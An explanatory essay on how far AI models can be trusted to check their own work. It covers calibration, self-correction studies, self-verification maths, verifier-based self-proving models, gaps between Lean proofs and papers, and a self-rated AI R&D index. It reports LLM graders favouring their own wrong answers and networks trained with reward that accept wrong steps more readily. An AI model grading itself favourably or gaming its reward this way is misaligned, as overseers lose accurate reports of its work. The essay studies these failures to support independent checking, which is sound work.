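For most trained networks, the more basic obstacle is that a proof needs a precise statement to prove, and "aligned" has no agreed formal definition. Harrison could verify HOL Light's kernel because the rules of its logic were already written down. Hibbard illustrates the difficulty with the rule "Do not kill any humans or allow them to be killed". If a hitman is about to shoot someone and only killing the hitman would stop him, no action satisfies the rule. Changing the rule to "minimise the number of deaths" creates an optimisation problem that a real agent can solve only approximately. Both versions also refer to people and deaths, so an agent has to apply them through a learned, imperfect model of the world.

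Without a definition of alignment to use in a proof, a developer might ask the network whether it is aligned. A "yes" is weak evidence if unreliable networks would usually give the same answer. Suppose the network is equally likely to be reliable or unreliable, and that 99 per cent of reliable networks and 90 per cent of unreliable ones would answer "yes". That answer then raises the probability that the network is reliable from 50 to only about 52 per cent. It would be much better evidence if unreliable networks rarely gave it, and only experiments can establish how often they do.

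## Measuring how well trained networks check their own work

To measure how often a model marks its own wrong answers as correct, experimenters need the right answers from a source other than the model. They have tested whether models can accurately estimate how likely their answers are to be right, correct their own mistakes, and grade their own work fairly.

### Stated confidence

A model is calibrated if about 80 per cent of the answers it gives with 80 per cent confidence are right, and the same holds at every other confidence level. Calibration alone may not help anyone tell right answers from wrong ones. For example, a model that gets a quarter of its answers right and gives every answer 25 per cent confidence is perfectly calibrated.

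Training can worsen calibration. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compared the probabilities GPT-4 gave to the options in multiple-choice exam questions with how often those options were right. The average gap grew from under one percentage point to about seven after the last stage of training, which teaches a model to follow instructions.

The choice of questions matters even more. For *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), Phan and colleagues asked models very hard academic questions and had them rate their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100 per cent. GPT-4o got about 3 per cent right, with a typical gap of about 90 points between confidence and accuracy. But the organisers had kept only questions that leading models of the time got wrong, which selected for misplaced confidence, so the gap doesn't show how overconfident GPT-4o was on ordinary questions. Newer models answer far more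 of these questions correctly, but their calibration also has to be measured on the kind of question they will be asked.

### Correcting an answer with and without help

Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, asked GPT-4 to solve 200 school mathematics problems, then to look for mistakes in its solutions and answer again. Accuracy fell from 95.5 per cent to 91.5 per cent after one review and 89 per cent after two, because the model changed more right answers to wrong ones than wrong answers to right ones.

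In a second version, the experimenters used the answer key to ask for a new attempt only when the answer was wrong. Accuracy rose to 97.5 per cent. This procedure can't lower the score because right answers are never retried, but the gain depends on someone already knowing which answers are wrong. Earlier papers had reported successful "self-correction" using such feedback.

Models can often correct a mistake that they fail to notice in their own work. In *Self-Correction Bench* (2025), Tsui gave 14 models the same errors both in a user's message and in the model's own unfinished answer. On average, the models failed to correct about 64 per cent of the errors in their own answers that they could correct in a user's message. Adding the word "Wait" after the error removed most of this difference. The models evidently had the knowledge to correct the errors, but nothing in their own answer prompted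 them to use it. These models were not trained to reason at length before answering, and models with that training do reconsider more often.

### Grading one's own answers

Developers often use a language model to grade its own output or that of other models. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, had models compare news summaries written by themselves, by other models and by people. GPT-4 identified its own summary in 73.5 per cent of pairs, where guessing would give 50, and it also tended to score its own summaries higher than human judges did. When the researchers trained models to recognise their own writing better, the models' preference for it also grew.

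*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen et al., 2025) tested whether models that grade answers are justified in preferring their own, using mathematics, factual questions and programming, where the right answer is known. Much of the preference shown by strong models was justified, because their answers were better. But when their own answer was wrong, stronger models were more likely than weaker ones to favour it over another model's right answer. Letting the grader reason at length before giving its verdict reduced this problem.

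A model may grade answers well on average but grade its own errors poorly, and those are the cases where its developer most needs an independent check.

### When self-checking is guaranteed to help

A model can gain from checking its own work even if it checks badly. *Self-Verifying Reflection Helps Transformers with CoT Reasoning* (Yu, Xia and colleagues, 2025) shows how good the checking has to be for this to help in a simplified setting.

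Suppose a problem takes n steps, and the model proposes a correct next step with probability μ. The same network then accepts or rejects the step. If it rejects the step, it tries again from the same position. Once it has accepted a wrong step, it can no longer reach the right answer. Its checking has two error rates:

- e₋ is the share of correct steps it rejects.
- e₊ is the share of wrong steps it accepts.

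On any one attempt, the model proposes and accepts a correct step with probability μ(1 − e₋), and a wrong one with probability (1 − μ)e₊. If it can keep trying until it accepts something, the probability that the accepted step is correct is

μ(1 − e₋) / [μ(1 − e₋) + (1 − μ)e₊]

A little algebra shows that this is at least μ exactly when

e₋ + e₊ ≤ 1

If the sum is below 1, checking strictly improves accuracy. A checker that tosses a coin has a sum of exactly 1 and changes nothing, so any checker better than chance helps. With μ = 0.9 and ten steps, the formula gives these results:

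| Checker | e₋ | e₊ | Problems solved | Average attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 35% | 10 |
| Mediocre | 0.1 | 0.4 | 62% | 12 |
| Coin toss | 0.5 | 0.5 | 35% | 20 |
| Blind to nearly all its mistakes | 0.1 | 0.98 | 32% | 11 |
| Worse than chance | 0.7 | 0.5 | 18% | 31 |

The fourth checker does slight harm because it rejects correct steps more often than incorrect ones. It would look competent if tested only on correct steps, since it approves 90 per cent of them.

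The theorem assumes unlimited attempts, each with the same odds. But a network that has just proposed a wrong step may well propose it again. When Yu and colleagues allowed for this, they found a stricter limit on e₋.

They also trained transformers with 1, 4 and 16 million parameters, tiny by current standards, to multiply whole numbers and solve Sudoku puzzles. The networks also learned to predict whether a rule-based program had marked steps in the training data as right or wrong. On harder problems of the kind they had trained on, such as multiplying six- to eight-digit numbers, rejecting steps and retrying raised the accuracy of the 4- and 16-million-parameter networks. The smallest networks did not reliably benefit, and the smallest multiplication network suffered from rejecting too many correct steps. The best 4-million-parameter Sudoku network did as well as OpenAI's o3-mini.

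Allowing a network to go back several steps helped in Sudoku but not in multiplication. A wrong Sudoku board often visibly breaks a rule, such as by having two 7s in the same row, but a wrong intermediate product can only be detected by recalculating it.

Learning to check also improved some networks' first attempts, even with checking switched off. Reinforcement learning, in which the network practises and is rewarded for right answers, then raised accuracy on familiar problems but barely changed it on longer ones. The networks rejected fewer correct steps but accepted more wrong ones, so they did not become better checkers overall. Wrongly rejecting a step uses up an attempt, and attempts were limited during training, so the networks earned more reward by accepting steps more readily.

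The rising score alone doesn't show that the network's judgement has improved. To find out, a developer has to measure e₋ and e₊ separately, as Yu and colleagues did with a checker that knew the right answers. The guarantee therefore depends on numbers that the network can't find by checking itself. It is unclear how far the results apply to large models that reason in ordinary language.

### Convincing a fixed verifier

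Another approach takes the final judgement away from the network. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes the Self-Proving Models of Amit and colleagues, in which a trained model must convince a fixed, hand-written verifier that each of its answers is correct. The verifier may question the model before deciding.

Finding a greatest common divisor is a simple example. Given 84 and 60, the model answers 12 and also supplies the numbers 3 and −4. The verifier checks that 12 divides both 84 and 60, and that

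3 × 84 − 4 × 60 = 12

Since 84 × (−2) + 60 × 3 = 12, any number that divides both 84 and 60 must also divide 12, so no common divisor is larger than 12. If the model claimed that the greatest common divisor was 6, it would have to find integers u and v with 84u + 60v = 6, but none exist because 84u + 60v is always a multiple of 12. If it claimed 24, it would fail the check that its answer divides both 84 and 60.

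The two requirements on such a system are quite different:

- Soundness belongs to the verifier. Whatever the model does, the verifier must not accept a wrong answer, except perhaps with some small probability.
- Success belongs to the model. It is the share of inputs, drawn from some stated source, on which the model gives a right answer and convinces the verifier.

A model that is badly trained, or trained to deceive, can fail to convince the verifier, but it can't make the verifier accept 6. Amit and colleagues trained a small transformer on this task. It convinced the verifier on about 60 per cent of inputs after training on examples of accepted exchanges, and on about 96 per cent when the examples also included the intermediate steps. For the remaining 4 per cent, the user gets no certified answer, which is inconvenient but not dangerous.

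PA can prove in advance that every answer this verifier accepts is correct. Löb's theorem doesn't prevent this, because the verifier accepts only claims about common divisors, and the guarantee is an ordinary fact about division rather than a statement of the form "if PA proves P, then P".

*Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) notes that self-proving models rely on hand-crafted verifiers. This limits the method, because nobody can write a verifier for a claim such as "this is good medical advice". A second language model could serve as the verifier, but soundness would then have to be tested by experiment again. *Trust but Verify* (2026) explains that a language model working near the limit of its competence may reject valid answers or miss a flaw in an argument.

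Asking more rounds of questions doesn't necessarily help. If a verifier misses a false claim half the time in each round, and the rounds are independent, it has about a one-in-a-million chance of missing the claim in all 20. But a model that misses a flaw because it doesn't understand the subject will probably miss it in every round.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

The kernel of a proof assistant can check proofs across much of mathematics. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model and announced them in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. The manuscripts form 372 families of related results and came from an evaluation in which OpenAI gave the model roughly 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*.

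*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reported four days later that about 42 per cent of the results had a complete proof in Lean, which would be about 156 of the 372 families. Lean's kernel has checked these proofs, so a reader who trusts the kernel doesn't need to trust the model. The other results have only a written argument from a model, with no mechanical check, and OpenAI warned that some of them could contain errors.

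OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts a day after releasing 722. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) attributes the withdrawals to a sign error, which invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI also revised fourteen others, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026), with changes ranging from repaired proofs to a corrected citation.

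People had closely read only a fraction of the 722 manuscripts, so the three withdrawals do not establish an error rate of 0.4 per cent. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard looked at thirty in his own field, number theory. He thought seven were relevant, and only one of those had a Lean proof. According to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or repairable but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is concerned about the proofs that Lean has not checked.

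Sutherland also wants OpenAI to publish the problems the model failed to solve. Without them, outsiders can't tell how often the model wrongly concluded that it had a proof, and they need that figure to judge the unchecked manuscripts.

OpenAI had avoided this difficulty in August 2026, when it published ten results from its model Astra and stated that the model had formalised all of them in Lean, according to a passage quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*. On 26 October OpenAI announced that a model had proved the existence of Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics. This later claim was harder to check than anything in the October batch. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, the company kept the 1,147-page proof private while a committee of five physicists decided what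 to do with it. Everyone else had only a report that a proof existed, so accepting the result meant trusting the model, the company or the committee.

### What a checked proof leaves open

After a kernel has accepted a proof, a person still has to judge whether the formal statement means what it should. Someone formalising the twin prime conjecture might write, "For every n there are two different primes p and q, both larger than n, with p − q at most 2." This omits the requirement that p be larger than q, which is easy to overlook. If p is smaller than q, then p − q is at most 2, so the statement follows directly from the fact that there are infinitely many primes. Lean would accept a proof of a few lines, but that proof wouldn't settle the twin prime conjecture.

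When Leech and colleagues wrote about the October release, nobody had yet confirmed that its formal statements matched the original problems. Checking the statements is much less work than checking the proofs, since a statement may take up half a page while its proof takes up hundreds. But a specialist has to do it, and must also read the definitions that the statement uses.

Even with the right statement, the formal proof may not be the proof in the manuscript. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, tested this with a true statement and a false proof. The statement is that

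x³ − x² − x + 1 ≥ 0 for every x ≥ −1

The correct factorisation is (x − 1)²(x + 1), which is never negative in this range. Their false proof used (x − 1)(x + 1)² instead, which is negative at x = 0. When they asked ChatGPT, running GPT-6 Astra, to write the false proof in Lean, it returned a valid proof with the correct factorisation, so the Lean proof did not confirm the written one.

In research, too, a formal proof can differ from the paper published with it. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can break down in finite time, and published a paper and a Lean proof. Bastounis and colleagues found places where the two differ. One lemma in the paper controls the first m derivatives of a solution using m + 4 derivatives of the given function. The closest theorem in the Lean code uses m + 5 derivatives, so it is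 weaker, and its proof sums a different series. A bound on the pressure and the argument for it also differ.

They do not conclude that the paper is wrong. Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, and OpenAI has replied that its models may have found two distinct proofs, as Hindustan Times reports. If so, the theorem is still proved, but mathematicians who want to understand it or reuse its lemmas can't rely on the Lean proof to show that the paper's proof is correct.

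GPT-6 Astra also helped find the mismatch. The researchers told it they suspected the lemma had been mistranslated and asked it to point out discrepancies, and it identified the extra derivative in under four minutes. The question was leading, so the model's agreement alone would have been weak evidence. Its answer was useful because it cited specific passages in the paper and the code, which the researchers could compare themselves.

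Bastounis and colleagues also present a theorem that faithful translation of mathematical prose is harder than the halting problem, because the prose can be ambiguous. Like Rice's theorem, this concerns a method that has to work in every case. It doesn't stop a mathematician from establishing that a particular formal statement correctly translates a particular text.

### An index that a developer's own models rated

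Most claims about AI systems have no proof kernel to check them. In September 2026 Anthropic published a measure of the share of its AI research and development that its model Claude "leads" under human supervision. The share rose from below 1 per cent in February to 26 per cent in August. Anthropic noted that its own models made the ratings.

The caveat matters because deciding whether a model "led" a piece of work takes judgement, and the grading experiments suggest that models may favour their own side. A steady bias would distort both figures but could not easily produce such a rise, whereas a bias that changed over the period could, for example if a newer model rated the later work more generously. Anthropic could test for this by having one fixed rater score both months again, and by asking people outside the company to rate a random sample without knowing which month each item came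 from. Until someone does this, the index is reasonable evidence of a large increase but weaker evidence for the figure of 26 per cent.

### How to judge a claim of reliability

These steps help assess a developer's claim that its model is reliable because the model checks its own work.

1. **Find out who checked.** Identify the person or program whose verdict decided that an answer was right. If it was the model itself, ask for its two error rates, e₋ and e₊, and for how the developer measured them. If it was a fixed program, ask what that program accepts and whether anyone has proved that it accepts nothing else.

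2. **Find out what they checked.** For a proof, read the formal statement and its definitions before anything else. For a test, compare the tasks with those the model will actually meet, and ask how many attempts the developer left out. A run without failures limits the failure rate to about 3/n only for tasks from the same source.

3. **Look for shared mistakes.** Ask whether an error by the model would also mislead the checker. Two copies of one model offer little independence, and a Lean kernel offers a lot. If the same model wrote both the formal statement and the proof, the kernel is independent for the proof but not for the statement.

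4. **Try to make the check fail.** Plant errors of the kind the model really makes, mix them with correct work, and count how many the checker accepts. If outsiders will be able to choose the inputs, let someone search for errors that get through, since a random sample will probably miss them. If nobody can describe a result that would have counted against the model, the check has not tested the claim.
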